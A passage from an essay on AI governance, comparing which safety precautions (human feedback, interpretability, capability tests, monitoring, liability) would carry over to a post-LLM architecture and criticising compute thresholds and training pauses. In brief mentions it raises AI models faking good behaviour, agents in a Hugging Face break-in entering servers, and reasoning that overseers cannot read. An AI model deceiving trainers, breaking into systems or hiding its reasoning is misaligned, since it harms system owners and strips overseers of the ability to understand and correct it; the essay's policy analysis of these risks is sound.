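| Human feedback on answers | Pre-training has supplied mostly decent behaviour to choose from | Much less, since good behaviour may be an act |
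| Studying the inside of transformers | The details of the network | Some methods may survive, most results won't |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The system stays as it was when tested | The tests survive, but each result expires sooner |
| Isolation, limited access and monitoring of actions | Nothing about how the system thinks | High, if whoever builds it uses them |
| Liability, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Companies and courts | High for companies, low for a secretive small team |

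Losing readable reasoning (the first row) would be serious. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could reconstruct the agents' aims because the agents had written them down in English. If the agents had reasoned in a form nobody could read, the investigators would have had only a record of which servers the agents had entered, and might well have kept the early theory that the agents were after the answers.

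Testing carries over imperfectly to the successor, which Byrnes expects to keep learning after its release. An AI that can't design a pathogen on the day of the test might work out how to do it a month later. Regulators would then have to test it repeatedly, as they inspect aircraft, rather than only once before release.

The more general a precaution is, the more likely it is to remain useful under a different approach. An organisation that has learned to isolate its experiments, heed its alarms and report accidents promptly will be better prepared for any kind of AI. A few precautions might even work better if developers build the successor as Greenblatt expects, by adding something to an LLM, because much of the research on LLMs would still apply. Byrnes recommends studying how the brain's reward system makes most people care about one another, since that is the only known case in which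 learning from reward has produced kindness.

### Limits on large training runs

Much AI regulation assumes that larger models are more dangerous. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A 2023 American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

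Such a threshold has practical advantages. Operations are easy to count, the count does not depend on the brand of chip, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. But Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the number is a poor guide to risk. At the time, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Two models with the same count can differ greatly in safety if only one has had safety training. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as chains of thought and access to tools, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training would, while adding little or nothing to the count.

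Small models also catch up. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years. A separate American threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was too low almost from the start, because one model exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

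Hooker expects the next big gain in efficiency to come from a different architecture, because today's networks learn rare facts very inefficiently and tend to forget old material when they learn new material. A new architecture would change how much ability a given amount of computation produces, and could suddenly make any fixed threshold irrelevant. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like successor would take 2 × 10^22 operations, which is 1/500 of the European threshold.

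Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked on an index of several measures that includes tests for the risks they care about. This would catch a small model that was good at hacking, but not the AI Byrnes fears, which would score badly on everything until shortly before it became superintelligent. Greenblatt's slower successor would begin as an enormous training run, so even the present European rule would probably cover it.

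When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on large training runs in 2023, Byrnes judged it probably good if transformative AI will be a scaled-up LLM, and probably counterproductive if it will come from quite different algorithms. Researchers barred from building bigger models would spend more time on better algorithms, which in his view are all that transformative AI still lacks. His reasoning is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect. It could be small, because testing algorithms also takes chips, and a pause might drive away the investors who pay for both kinds of research.

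Whether a pause would delay dangerous AI on average depends on how likely it is that scale is the route there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would delay the danger by two years if scale is the route and bring it forward by one year if new algorithms are. The pause then delays the danger on average if the chance that scale is the route is more than one in three. If the pause would bring the danger forward by only two months, the chance needs to be only more than one in thirteen. A person can therefore doubt that LLMs will reach AGI and still favour a pause, unless she is very sure of her doubts or thinks a pause could bring the danger forward by a lot.

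Byrnes would rather slow progress on algorithms. He asks researchers not to publish ideas that might lead to transformative AI, and their employers not to make careers depend on open publication. He points out that a company like SpaceX publishes far less than AI companies. He expects this to gain a little time at most. Withholding research would also hide it from outsiders who might spot a danger, which is a serious drawback if the successor arrives suddenly. He thinks regulation is even less promising, because the people he worries about are writing papers about toy models, and no government is likely to forbid that.

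He also warns that campaigns against LLMs can help the wrong people. Researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful often describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust, and can present themselves as allies of anyone who dislikes LLMs. Funding alternatives to LLMs carries a similar risk. Governments that worry that the field is too concentrated have good reason to pay for alternatives, and investors have already given LeCun's company about $1 billion to develop one. But if LLMs have a ceiling and Byrnes is right about what would come after them, that money shortens the delay the ceiling would otherwise provide. A funder could reduce the risk by requiring each project on a new kind of AI to study how people would control it, while the system is still too weak to do harm.
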